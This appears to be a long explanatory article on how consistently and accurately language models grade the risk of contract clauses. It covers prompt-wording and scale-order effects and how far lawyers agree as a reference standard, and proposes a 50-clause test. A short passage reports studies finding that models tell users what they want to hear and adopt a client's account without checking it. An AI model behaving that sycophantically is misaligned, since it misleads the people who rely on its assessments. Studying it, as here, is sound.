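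Haldar and Hockenmaier tested voting on the summary-checking task. Taking the majority of three runs raised accuracy, averaged over consistent and inconsistent summaries, by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points compared with a typical single run. They also switched off sampling, which made the output repeatable but lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points. These drops were no larger than the ordinary variation between runs, so the safer reading is that switching off sampling did not improve accuracy, although Haldar and Hockenmaier regard it as a trade-off between consistency and performance. Switching off sampling also hides the model's uncertainty, because a clause with a 60% chance of being graded "high" under sampling and a clause with a 99% chance both come out "high" every time.

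### Errors that repeat

Majority voting makes the model's most frequent grade more likely to be the final one, even when that grade is wrong. If a model gives a clause the same wrong grade in 60% of runs and the reference grade in the other 40%, a majority vote over five runs is wrong 68% of the time.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) measured consistency and accuracy separately. Two small models that run on a local computer, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each scored 300 chatbot answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Nine people scored the same answers and agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs of scorers.

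| Model | Same score in all three runs | Correlation with human scores | Average difference from human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 23.0 points too high |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 9.5 points too high |

The model with the more repeatable scores was less accurate. The severity bias remained even though Tiwari averaged each model's three scores before comparing them with the human scores. The judges were small models and the answers came from a very weak chatbot, so the size of the bias is little guide to current models.

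However, the same pattern can occur with a stronger model. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 graded 15 handwritten university exams twice. The two sets of scores agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.96, but both were systematically higher than the human grader's.

Comparing a model's scores with those of other models can expose a bias that rerunning the model can't. In *MÖVE*, a German benchmark for public administration, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o Mini ten times on the same answers and compared it with two other model judges. Scores for the same answer varied two to four times as much between judges as between runs. For faithfulness to a source, GPT-4o Mini gave an average score of 0.823, while Mistral-Large-3 gave 0.898.

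## Does the grade change when only the prompt changes?

Two lawyers using the same model rarely type the same instructions. One asks it to "grade this clause for liability exposure", lists the levels from 1 to 4 and pastes in a single clause. The other asks "how exposed is our client?", lists the levels from 4 down to 1 and pastes in ten clauses at once. These differences don't change the clause or the deal, so the grade should stay the same. Experiments on other tasks suggest that it would often change. No study seems to have measured how much clause risk grades vary with the prompt.

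Other prompt changes should affect the grade on some dimensions but not others. In the hosting deal, switching from the customer's viewpoint to the provider's lowers exposure from 4 to 1 but leaves validity at 2, because the same court would rule on the same clause.

| Change | Validity grade | Exposure grade |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded instructions, reordered levels, letters instead of numbers | Same | Same |
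| New party names, or a batch of clauses instead of one | Same | Same |
| Different governing law | Can change | Can change |
| Removed exception | Can change | Usually changes |
| Other party's viewpoint | Same | Usually changes |

### Nine ways to ask whether a claim is covered

American courts often read a disputed term as an ordinary speaker of English would, and at least one federal judge has asked chatbots what such terms mean. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025), the largest legal experiment on question wording, tested that practice on 138 short insurance scenarios. In one, a policy covers car accessories "while in or on the car", and an accident damages the driver's GPS system.

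The researchers used nine wordings to ask whether each loss was covered. The simplest ended "yes or no?" and another ended "no or yes?". In others, they asked whether the loss was *not* covered, whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or which of two lettered options was right. They tested all nine on GPT-4 and 14 smaller or older models, and took each answer from the probabilities of the first token, so random token choices can't explain the differences in the answers.

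Of the 2,070 combinations of scenario and model, only nine produced the same judgment under all nine wordings. This count exaggerates the models' inconsistency, because a single differing answer breaks unanimity. GPT-4 was unanimous on only five of the 138 scenarios, but at least seven of its nine answers agreed on 125 of them. Some of the wordings would also confuse a person, such as asking whether one disagrees that somebody is not covered. Even without the four most troublesome wordings, only a third of the combinations were unanimous.

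Three models each gave the same judgment on all 138 scenarios when asked the plain yes-or-no question. Reversing the question reveals when a model is repeating one answer regardless of the scenario, because "yes" now means that the loss is not covered. A legal team can run a similar check by asking in separate sessions whether a clause is high-risk and whether it is acceptable. If the model says yes to both, neither answer is reliable.

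Models that reason before answering would probably do better than these did. But Purushothama and colleagues also warn of "prompt shopping", in which someone rewords the prompt until the model gives the answer they want. A salesperson waiting for a green grade has a reason to do this.

### The order and names of the levels

Changing the grading scale can affect grades as much as changing the question. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) had five models grade chatbot answers from 1 to 5, then altered the grading prompt and counted how many grades changed. The table shows results for two of the models on a set of 2,780 answers.

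| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Levels listed from 5 down to 1 | 23.6% | 46.2% |
| Levels listed in random order | 22.6% | 34.9% |
| Letters instead of numbers | 18.2% | 30.5% |
| Roman numerals instead of numbers | 16.5% | 33.0% |
| An example answer worth 5 added | 45.5% | 36.5% |

Listing the grade levels in reverse order changed nearly a quarter of GPT-4o's grades, by an average of 1.2 levels. Yet the grades' correlation with human scores rose slightly, from 0.567 to 0.584. A team that checked only overall accuracy would not have noticed that so many individual grades had changed.

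The example answer differs from the other changes because it gives the model new information about what a good answer looks like. It tended to make the grades more accurate, but examples that scored 1 to 4 pulled several models' grades towards those scores. Li, Dou and colleagues began their research after noticing this in a grader for a financial-advice assistant, where one example of a 4-point answer shifted the scores of unrelated answers. A rubric whose only sample clause is graded yellow could likewise produce too many yellow grades.

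All these runs used temperature 0, but the experiment had no baseline of repeated identical prompts, so some of the changes may be ordinary run-to-run variation. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, supply that baseline. They reversed the numbers themselves, so that 1 meant "excellent" instead of 5, and converted each new score back by subtracting it from 6. They then calculated

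Δ = A_floor − A_flip

where A_floor is how often two runs of the original prompt agree, and A_flip is how often the original and converted scores agree.

On a set of news summaries, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 kept the same scores about equally often when the numbers were reversed (A_flip of 0.808 and 0.819). Gemma almost always repeated its scores when the prompt stayed the same (0.977), so the reversal caused nearly all of its changes. GPT-5.4 repeated its scores only 0.862 of the time, so most of its changes would have happened without the reversal. The gap between these two agreement rates, Δ, was 0.169 for Gemma and 0.042 for GPT-5.4. Across seven models and five sets of material, Δ exceeded the researchers' threshold of 0.02 in 30 of 35 cases.

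Risk scales differ in which end means high risk. The contract-revision prompt by Xu, Wang and colleagues uses A for the highest risk, whereas an A at school is the best mark. Nobody seems to have tested whether the school meaning biases risk grades in the wrong direction, but a team can easily grade the same clauses with the scale in each direction and compare the results.

A level's position in the list affects how often a model picks it. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rotated the five levels so that each score appeared equally often in every position. A model that ignored position would pick each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the level listed last 31.4% of the time and the one listed first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no preference. When one prompt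 asked for several scores, the order of the criteria also changed the results, so a prompt that grades validity, exposure and remediability together should be tested with the three in different orders.

Averaging over several random orders helped the models with the strongest bias, and three orders gave roughly two-thirds of the gain from ten. Li, Dou and colleagues advise against random order, but they tested only one scrambled list, which can confuse a model without cancelling out its bias.

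### Names and batches

There appear to be no experiments on party names or batches of clauses. The nearest evidence on batches comes from comparisons of chatbot answers. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had 13 models compare pairs of answers to 650 questions, showing each pair in both orders. Even the best models had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. The researchers think models apply different criteria to different pairs, and having a model write out its criteria first reduced the inconsistency by 16.1%.

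If the same is true of grades, a model could grade a mildly one-sided indemnity as safe among nine terrible clauses and as risky among nine harmless ones. This is only a conjecture, but it is worth testing because many contract tools grade a whole document at once.

### Wording or chance?

Suppose a model grades a clause red 60% of the time and yellow 40% with one version of the instructions, and the reverse with another. With random sampling on, one run of each version agrees 48% of the time, compared with 52% for two runs of the same version, so changing the wording adds little disagreement. At temperature 0, the first version always gives red and the second always gives yellow. Two lawyers using different versions would each see a perfectly stable grade but would never get the same one.

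*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in Qwen3.6-27B, a model that compared pairs of answers under 48 wordings of the instructions. When the temperature was lowered from 1 to 0, the chance that two identical prompts got different verdicts fell from 35% to 0.6%, but the paper's measure of how much the verdicts depended on wording rose almost fivefold, from 0.011 to 0.054. That measure rose less in another model, Gemma4-31B.

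Chance variation can easily look like an effect of wording. In one control, researchers labelled identical prompts as if they were different versions, so the true effect was zero. With two runs per prompt, the usual estimate of the effect was 0.041, and correcting for chance reduced it to −0.005. A team that tries each wording once and compares the results will therefore blame the wording for changes that would have happened anyway.

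### Edits that should move the grade

A model that grades every clause yellow passes all of these tests. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore measured both whether models ignore edits that keep the meaning the same and whether they respond to edits that change it. Seven models judged whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. Some edits changed only the style, format or word order, while others made the claim broader or more certain.

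The models kept their verdict after 94.5% of the neutral edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the meaningful ones. They changed it most often (44.5%) when an edit widened the claim, for example to a new field. The rate was 37.9% when an edit removed a stated condition, and only 21.0% when it removed a hedge such as "may". Contracts depend heavily on small words like these. If the hosting contract caps the provider's liability at twelve months' fees, "except for loss of customer data", deleting those six words moves the customer's exposure from 1 to 4.

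Neutral edits are surprisingly hard to write. Three people checked every edit, and only 96 of the 190 meant to be neutral passed. Some early edits added padding such as "as is well known", which asserts something the original did not. Software researchers have had similar trouble. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports 561,297 tests that compared a model's outputs before and after such edits, and found that false alarms remained a major challenge. In a contract, even a seemingly stylistic edit, such as replacing "including" with "namely", can turn an open list into a closed one.

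*Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name the statutes that applied in Chinese criminal cases after the prompt was changed. When the researchers changed a material fact, such as intent, GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 for changing its answer and 0.69 for naming the right statutes afterwards. When they added misleading but legally irrelevant material, such as an invented authority, its answer stayed the same only 5.7% of the time. These additions were deliberate attempts to mislead, so the figure is weak evidence of how the model handles innocent rewording. It is still relevant to contracts, because the counterparty often writes the text being graded and benefits from a low risk grade.

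### Planted defects

Researchers can also test whether a model detects flaws added to a contract on purpose. Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) did this in *Better Call CLAUSE* with more than 7,500 contract files. (Their benchmark is unrelated to the CLAUSE rubric in Narayanan and Singh's study.) They used a language model to add five kinds of flaw: ambiguity, omission, inconsistent terminology, broken structure and contradiction. Each kind came in two forms, one that conflicted with another part of the contract and one that conflicted with the law.

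Four models then classified each contract as containing a discrepancy or not. Roy Choudhury and colleagues rank Gemini 2.5 Flash first because it flagged over 90% of the altered contracts in the main set. But the models also flagged some of the originals, and the table shows how often they did so for legal ambiguities in that set, calculated from the paper's accuracy and precision figures.

| Model | Altered contracts flagged | Original contracts flagged | Accuracy |
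|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 95% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 77% | 73% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69% | 88% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 82% | 33% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged nearly everything, and three of the four models flagged the original contracts more often than the versions with added defects. Some flags on the originals may be fair, since real contracts contain ambiguities. But that wouldn't explain why GPT-4o-mini raised far fewer flags after a defect was added, which suggests a problem with the set-up as well as the model. The models are also old by now. The safest conclusion is that a high catch rate is uninformative without the flag rate on the original contracts.

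The benchmark tests whether models detect planted flaws, not how they grade risk, and a planted flaw does not necessarily make a clause riskier for the client. Three language-technology researchers, not lawyers, checked the sample of flaws. To test risk grading more directly, researchers could have a model grade each clause before and after the flaw is added, then count how often the risk grade rises.

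Omissions need special care because a tool that grades one clause at a time can't give a missing clause a red grade. Roy Choudhury and colleagues cite a dispute in which a missing waiver of consequential damages (knock-on losses such as lost profits) led to a liability of $14.5 million, more than twenty times the contract fee.

### The other party's viewpoint

When a user tells a model "we act for the supplier", the model should take that into account in its grade, because the client's exposure depends on which party it is. Adding "I think this clause is fine" shouldn't change the grade, because the user's opinion doesn't affect that exposure.

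No experiment seems to have tested this on clause grades, but *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a study of how language models resolve contract disputes, offers useful methods. The study rewrote contracts that favoured the buyer so that they favoured the seller. It also asked each question twice in separate sessions, once about whether party A should win and once about party B. In another check, it gave the models only the contract's title, and the answers seemed to reflect what such contracts usually contain. A legal team can copy that check by submitting only the heading "Limitation of liability". If the grade matches the one for the full clause every time, the model may be ignoring the clause's wording.

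Some evidence suggests that models tell users what they want to hear. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared how seven models, including GPT-5, judged a person's conduct in an independent evaluation and in a reply to that person. Models that had judged the conduct wrong often did not say so in the reply. The problem is harder to spot in legal work. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of simulated legal consultations, found that models could adopt a client's account without checking it and then build a legal argument to support it.

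Taking a side is part of a lawyer's job, as *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) points out, but a model in that role may leave out facts that hurt its side. The validity grade is a useful control because it should not depend on which side the model represents. If a model rates an exclusion of liability as probably enforceable when acting for the supplier and probably unenforceable when acting for the customer, its assigned role is influencing the grade.

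### A test with 50 clauses

A legal team can run a two-sided test on its own contracts. It starts with 50 clauses that cover every level of the scale, and grades one dimension at a time. Each clause gets five neutral changes:

- the same instructions in different words
- the levels in reverse order
- letters instead of numbers
- new party names
- a batch of ten clauses instead of one

The team also makes two meaningful edits for each clause. One changes the text, by removing an exception or choosing a different governing law, and the other switches the client. Switching the client should make no difference to validity, so for validity the team needs a second change to the text instead.

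Before the model grades any clauses, two lawyers write down the grade they expect after each meaningful edit and confirm that the neutral changes don't affect the risk. They should replace any edit that doesn't move the risk to a different level, such as the $24,000 cap in the hosting deal, which left the customer's exposure at 4. About half of the edits should lower the grade, so that a model can't do well by raising the grade after every change.

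The team also runs each original prompt five more times to measure how much the grades vary when the prompt stays the same. This gives 650 grades in all: 50 first grades, 250 repeats, 250 after neutral changes and 100 after meaningful edits. The table shows invented results for a model on a four-level scale, alongside results for a grader that always answers "2" and one that picks levels at random.

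| Result | Model | Always "2" | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved when nothing changed | 4% | 0% | 75% |
| Moved wrongly after a neutral change | 14% | 0% | 75% |
| Failed to move after a meaningful edit | 30% | 100% | 25% |
| Moved the wrong way after a meaningful edit | 8% | 0% | 38% |

The model wrongly changed its grade on 35 of the 250 neutral changes to the prompt (14%). Since 4% of grades change even when the prompt stays the same, the prompt changes account for about 10 of those 14 percentage points. The model also failed to change its grade on 30 of the 100 meaningful edits. With so few edits, the true failure rate could plausibly be between 22% and 40%.

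The team should report unwarranted grade changes and missed grade changes separately. Averaging the two error rates gives 50% for a grader that never changes its grade and for one that always does, though both are useless. A random grader also misses warranted changes less often than the model does, so a low rate of missed changes is a good sign only if unwarranted changes are also rare.

The team can also check which prompt changes and which clauses produced the 35 wrong moves. If most of them followed the switch from numbers to letters, the team can keep the numbers. If seven clauses moved under all five changes, those clauses are probably on the boundary between two grades and should go to a lawyer. Moves between a grade that a lawyer reviews and one that nobody reviews should be counted separately, even if they are only one level.

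## How reliable are lawyers as the standard?

The 50-clause test relies on two lawyers to write down the grades they expect, and a model can't match both of them where they disagree. Suppose they give the same grade to 80% of clauses. A model that reproduces the first lawyer's grades then scores 80% against the second. Another lawyer would do no better, but 80% would be a poor score on a task where lawyers agree 98% of the time. It is therefore hard to interpret a model's accuracy without knowing how often lawyers agree on the same clauses.

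### Senior lawyers and ten contracts

Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of models with contract reviewers in *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers*. They work for Onit, a legal software company, and so had a commercial interest in the result. The study used ten anonymised procurement contracts from the United States and New Zealand, half to be reviewed from the buyer's side and half from the supplier's. Each reviewer received background on the deal and a playbook, decided whether the contract met each of the playbook's standards, and located the text each decision was based on.

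Martin and colleagues used the majority view of the senior lawyers as the reference and scored junior lawyers, outsourced reviewers and six models against it. Newer models have long since replaced all six. The table includes only the model that did best at identifying issues.

| Reviewer | Agreement within the group | Share of flagged issues that were correct | Share of issues found | F-score, identifying issues | F-score, locating the text |
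|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior lawyers | 0.72 | Reference | Reference | Reference | Reference |
| Junior lawyers | 0.77 | 88% | 85% | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Outsourced reviewers | 1.00 | 93% | 82% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | Not reported | 84% | 91% | 0.87 | 0.69 |

The F-score combines the share of flags that were correct with the share of issues found, and is high only if both are high. The outsourcers' F-score for locating text was 0.03 higher than the best model's, a difference Martin and colleagues call trivial. GPT-4's lead of 0.01 over junior lawyers at identifying issues calls for the same caution.

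The senior lawyers, who set the standard, agreed with one another least. The paper doesn't report how each of them scored against the majority, so a reader can't tell whether 0.87 is better or worse than a typical senior lawyer's score. The outsourcers agreed with one another perfectly, but that doesn't show they were accurate, since they all missed the same 18% or so of the issues in the reference.

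The agreement figures are Cronbach's alpha, a different measure from Krippendorff's. It is equivalent to the averaged intraclass correlation for consistency, the version that tends to come out highest. If the graders' scores vary by similar amounts, the formula is

α = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

where k is the number of graders and r is the average correlation between two of them. With three graders and an average correlation of 0.46, alpha is 0.72. With nine graders and the same correlation, it is 0.88, although no two of them agree any better. Martin and colleagues' description of their method doesn't give the number of people in each group, so the figures for the groups aren't strictly comparable. The alpha of 0.92 for all the human reviewers together may be high partly because it covers more people.

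### Agreement on other legal judgements

Lawyers can agree closely if they have detailed rules. In the CLAUDETTE project, which grades the fairness of consumer terms, two annotators independently labelled ten additional contracts, and Lippi and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.871. The test used new contracts because the three people who labelled the original 50 had worked too closely together for a fair test. Lippi and colleagues had also corrected some of the original labels after looking at the mistakes of early versions of their software. This can catch human errors, but it also lets the software influence the standard used to judge it.

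The two annotators had studied the project's guidelines, so their kappa shows that trained people can apply its rules consistently. It is weaker evidence that lawyers without those rules would reach the same view of what is unfair. *Unfair clause detection in terms of service across multiple languages* (Galassi, Lagioia and colleagues, 2024) cites the same 0.871 for a later collection of 50 contracts in each of four languages. The same experts labelled that collection, but the figure comes from ten contracts in English.

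*ACORD* (Wang, Zubkov and colleagues, 2025), a collection of contract clauses, is the closest match to lawyers grading the risk of the same clause. Lawyers and student annotators rated the clauses from one to five stars for their usefulness as models for drafting, not for their risk. On 21% of the ratings, the annotators differed significantly on the score or disagreed about whether the clause was relevant at all. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to differences in users' experience, industry and needs, which could also affect risk grades.

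Agreement can be far lower when the question is open. In *JUDGEBERT* (2025), annotators judged how well one sentence preserved the legal meaning of another. They gave the same answer 26% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.10. *JUDGEBERT* treats this as unproblematic because the judgement depends on each lawyer's interpretation. Even if that is right, a model's score against such labels is weak evidence of its legal ability. Five reviewers in *Summarisation of German Judgments in conjunction with a Class-based Evaluation* (2025) also differed slightly on what counts as an error in legal reasoning.

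Many legal datasets don't show how much annotators disagree. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) notes that many studies of legal text use only one annotator or don't report agreement. Its own annotators reached a kappa of 0.65 when they classified court decisions as formalistic or not.

### Lawyers' forecasts of their own cases

A validity grade forecasts what a court would do, so how accurately lawyers forecast matters as well as how often they agree. *Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues, 2010) compared 481 forecasts by American lawyers with the outcomes of their cases. While the cases were heading for trial, the lawyers stated the minimum outcome they would count as a win and their chance of getting it. On average, they gave themselves a 64% chance of meeting that goal, and 57% did.

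| Lawyer's side | Average forecast | Met the goal | Said afterwards that they had met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil plaintiff | 65% | 52% | 60% |
| Civil defendant | 65% | 63% | 70% |
| Prosecution | 73% | 67% | 77% |
| Criminal defendant | 50% | 44% | 60% |

Lawyers' forecasts were further off at both ends of the confidence range than on average. Those who put their chances at 45% or less gave an average forecast of 27%, but 48% of them met their goal. Only 70% of those who were 86% to 100% confident met theirs, according to UC Irvine's *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*. More confident lawyers did succeed more often, but the forecasts were too extreme. Overconfidence of this size could change a clause's grade, since the illustrative validity scale gives a 1 to a clause with a 95% chance of enforcement and a 2 to one with a 70% chance.

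Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were as overconfident as the others, with an average forecast of 63% and a success rate of 55%, against 65% and 57%. The researchers also asked some lawyers to list reasons they might fail before giving a forecast, but this didn't change the average forecast. However, Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues cite an earlier Dutch study in which criminal lawyers who handled more cases a year in one field were better calibrated. A team choosing lawyers to set reference grades may therefore do better to look for recent work on similar contracts than for seniority.

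These lawyers were forecasting the outcomes of cases they were paid to win, and 59% of the cases settled, so they partly controlled the outcomes. A lawyer who grades a clause for no particular client has less reason to be optimistic. In other experiments, students randomly assigned to one side of a dispute tended to overestimate the strength of that side's case, which suggests the role causes some of the bias. A reference panel should therefore include lawyers who usually act for the other side.

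The wording of the question matters too. Fox and Birke (2002), in *Forecasting Trial Outcomes*, found that lawyers give a higher probability to an outcome when it is described in more detail. A rubric that lists five ways a court could strike down a clause may therefore produce harsher validity grades than one that just says "unenforceable".

### Three lawyers, one clause

Suppose a supplier is about to sign a contract worth $100,000 with this clause: "Supplier's total liability shall not exceed $10,000, except for breach of Section 9." Three lawyers grade the supplier's liability exposure on the illustrative four-level scale. Two of them see a cap at 10% of the contract value and give the clause a 1. The third looks up Section 9, which covers customer data, estimates that a leak of every record would cost $1.2 million, and gives the clause a 4.

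If three lawyers grade a clause 1, 1 and 4, a majority vote makes the reference grade 1. Averaging makes it 2, which stands for a loss of between $10,000 and $100,000 that none of the three lawyers expects.

The lawyers reach a different answer if they discuss the clause. The first two read Section 9 and accept that the cap doesn't cover a leak, but they think the worst realistic leak would involve half of the records and cost $600,000. The third still thinks a full leak is realistic but defers to them, and they record a 3. A model that answered 3 would be right only under this method, not the other two.

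Discussion works best here because it exposes a mistake that remained after the vote. But it can also make the most senior or stubborn person's view the reference. If the lawyers write down their grades separately before the discussion, the team can see who changed their mind and why.

Projects use several of these methods. Wang and colleagues averaged the star ratings and sent disputes to a panel of lawyers. *JUDGEBERT* used a majority vote for two of its other labels and broke ties at random, which made some of its reference answers random. In *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism*, one of the researchers, who had a legal background, settled every disagreement. An arbiter always produces an answer, but where the law is unsettled, that answer may only be a third opinion.

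### Why lawyers disagree

The first two lawyers in the example were careless because they didn't look up Section 9. If the team had sent them the clause without that section, they would have lacked a fact they needed. The remaining disagreement, between 3 and 4, is a difference in risk appetite, meaning how unlikely an event must be before a lawyer can ignore it. Lawyers can also disagree about the law, for example when no court has ruled on a type of clause.

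Better procedure reduces only carelessness, which a second reading catches, and missing facts, which a complete file supplies. For example, Lippi and colleagues note that a mutual right to end a contract may be fair in general but unfair if the consumer would lose apps they had paid for. Once everyone has read the same file carefully, more procedure may only pressure people into agreeing.

A second Onit study shows all of these causes, although it covers invoices instead of contracts. In *Better Bill GPT*, Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues (2025) had nine experienced reviewers check 50 legal invoices against billing guidelines to set the reference. Cronbach's alpha for their decisions on whether to dispute individual charges was 0.83, which the paper describes as a high level of consistency. But with nine graders, that implies an average correlation of only about 0.35 between any two of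 them. For the reasons, Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among several graders, was 0.33. The reviewers may therefore have agreed little better on whether to dispute a charge than on why.

A separate group of 11 reviewers decided whether each invoice broke the guidelines, then whether they would dispute it in practice, given concerns such as the client relationship. The two answers differed for 20% of invoices on average. Among the four experienced lawyers, the figure ranged from 0% to 43%, so people with similar experience used their discretion very differently. On average, the group's first answers matched the reference for 72% of invoices and their second answers for 78%, which suggests that the reference panel had also used some discretion.

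Whitehouse and colleagues suggest that fatigue, ambiguous guidelines and missing background on the legal work also lowered the reviewers' scores, but they didn't test these explanations separately. A team could test its own lawyers by having them grade some clauses twice, a few weeks apart, and then a third time with the full file. Changes at the second grading would point to carelessness, and changes at the third would point to missing facts.

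### One right grade or several?

One argument for using expert consensus is that nothing better is available. Few clauses reach court, and clients already pay for lawyers' judgement. Combining opinions also removes some individual mistakes. If there is one right grade and each of three lawyers independently finds it 80% of the time, a majority finds it 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 90% of the time.

Simulations in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) support collecting several opinions per item. When the simulations used human ratings to choose the best model judge, moving from one rating per item to three helped more than any other change tested. But collecting more opinions is expensive. Wang and colleagues estimate that their annotations would have cost over $1 million at market rates.

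But this argument assumes that each clause has one right grade. Guerdan and colleagues call a rating task indeterminate if more than one answer can be correct. Most tests make graders choose a single answer, which loses information. Suppose 60% of lawyers grade a clause red and 40% grade it yellow. They might all think both grades are defensible, or each group might think the other is wrong. The grades would look the same in either case, so collecting more of them wouldn't show which is true.

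Their alternative is a response set, in which each grader marks every answer they consider reasonable. An invented test shows how this can change which model looks better. Of 100 clauses, 60 have one correct grade, and 40 could reasonably be yellow or red. The lawyers habitually choose red for those 40. Model A grades all 60 clear clauses correctly and grades the other 40 yellow. Model B makes ten mistakes on the clear clauses and grades the other 40 red.

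| Scored against | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyers' single grades | 60% | 90% |
| All the grades they consider reasonable | 100% | 90% |

Model B scores better on the single grades, although only B made any real mistakes. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the final version of the paper by Guerdan and colleagues, found this problem in practice. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the usual method selected model judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

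If lawyers mark every level as reasonable, a model graded against response sets can't fail. Response sets also don't settle who should read the contract when yellow and red are both accepted but send it to different people. A sensible compromise is to keep a single reference grade where the lawyers agree after reading the full file, and to accept more than one where they still differ. The company can then choose which of the accepted grades decides how the contract is handled, since it will bear the loss.

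## How closely do model grades match lawyers' grades?

The most direct test would have lawyers and a model grade the same clauses under the same rubric. Three studies of contract clauses come close, but each leaves out part of this comparison. One reports models' grades but not lawyers', one tests whether models can find clauses, and one compares a tool with court rulings only on whether a clause is enforceable. Better comparisons exist for other legal tasks, such as grading exam answers or estimating whether a dispute will go to court. In those, models often match lawyers about as well as lawyers match one another, but agreement tends to be weaker on broad judgements of quality than on narrow questions.

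### Clause grades without lawyers' grades

One study, by Narayanan and Singh, reports only models' grades. Four models drafted clauses, and a council of three models graded them. The study combined 22 types of clause, 34 ways in which a clause can fail and three kinds of customer, making 2,244 prompts and 8,976 drafts. Some drafts failed. The results section gives the number of graded drafts as 8,956, but its counts for the five levels add up to 8,869, which is also the figure in the conclusion.

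| Level | Meaning | Drafts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-ready | 2,120 | 23.9% |
| 2 | Generally safe | 1,493 | 16.8% |
| 3 | Ambiguous or risk-prone | 3,222 | 36.3% |
| 4 | Problematic or potentially unenforceable | 2,027 | 22.9% |
| 5 | Highly dangerous or litigious | 7 | Under 0.1% |

All four drafting models were small and cheap. GPT-5.4 Nano did best, with only 12.8% of its drafts at level 4 or 5, compared with 25.5% to 27.9% for the other three.

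Each of the council's three models graded a draft on all nine dimensions, then ranked the other models' gradings, which were anonymised. The top-ranked grading became the council's grade, so each result is a single model's grading rather than the outcome of a vote. The paper doesn't report how often the other two models disagreed. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was on the council and also wrote some of the drafts. These got the worst grades, so there is no obvious sign of bias towards its own drafts, although other graders might have graded them even lower.

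One of the nine dimensions, "test robustness", is whether a draft would stay stable if the prompt changed, which a grader can't observe in a single draft. Gemini's drafts got their worst scores on this dimension. Because the worst score sets the final grade, a guess about robustness could by itself make a clause look risky.

Narayanan and Singh planned for people to review about 10% of the drafts, partly by picking out the high grades and the exceptions. The paper and its appendices don't report how often these reviewers agreed with the council, and the paper lists studies of agreement between raters as future work. Any agreement figure would need to be broken down by level, because reviewers who see mostly high grades can catch false alarms but will rarely see a dangerous clause that the council graded 1. The council graded 36.3% of drafts at level 3, but nobody can yet tell how many of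 those would worry a lawyer.

### Finding clauses and checking enforceability

The task in *ContractEval* is to find text in contracts, although Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the benchmark as a test of identifying legal risk. They gave 19 models 4,128 contract-question pairs covering 41 categories. One question is when the contract takes effect. Law students with 70 to 100 hours of special training had already marked the correct passages, supervised by experienced lawyers.

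GPT-4.1 mini had the highest F-score, 0.644. A model got credit only if its answer covered the whole marked passage. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F-score of only 0.497, but its answers overlapped most closely with the marked words. Newer models would probably do better on both measures. Even a perfect score would only show that a model can find every liability cap, not that it can judge how harmful each one is.

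*ContractNerd* (Sinkala, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool for tenants and employees on a task closer to grading. The tool used the model Llama 3.3 to classify 102 lease clauses as enforceable or unenforceable. The clauses came from leases that had led to litigation, so the answers could be checked against court rulings. The tool classified 85.3% of the clauses correctly, compared with about 68% for always answering "enforceable".

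The published percentages are consistent with a tool that flagged 32 clauses, 25 of them correctly, and missed another eight. Those counts give a Cohen's kappa of 0.66. This is a respectable result, but it covers only one dimension, validity, which had only two levels. The nearest commercial rival, goHeather, was right on 74.6% of the clauses, but the sample is so small that the difference could be due to chance. Litigated clauses are also unlikely to be typical of lease clauses in general.

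Sinkala and colleagues' tool also grades clauses as high, medium or low risk, but the study doesn't compare those grades with an expert's, and they need checking. The tool's instructions define high risk as a clear violation of the law in common situations, yet for New Jersey it labelled a clause that lets an employer dismiss an employee at any time as both high-risk and enforceable. The high-risk grade seems to mix the chance that a court enforces the clause with the harm to the employee if it does.

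The paper lists both tools' risk grades for eight lease clauses, and the grades match on four. For a clause that makes the tenant liable for early termination fees "as specified", ContractNerd graded the risk low because such clauses are standard, while goHeather graded it high because the clause gives no amount. Clayton Gillette, a professor of contract law at New York University, commented on the tools' explanations but didn't grade the clauses. Both tools gave a high risk grade to a clause that waives the tenant's right to ask a court to interpret the lease. Gillette doubted ContractNerd's explanation that the law prohibits such a waiver, because a tenant who freely agrees to one may be bound by it.

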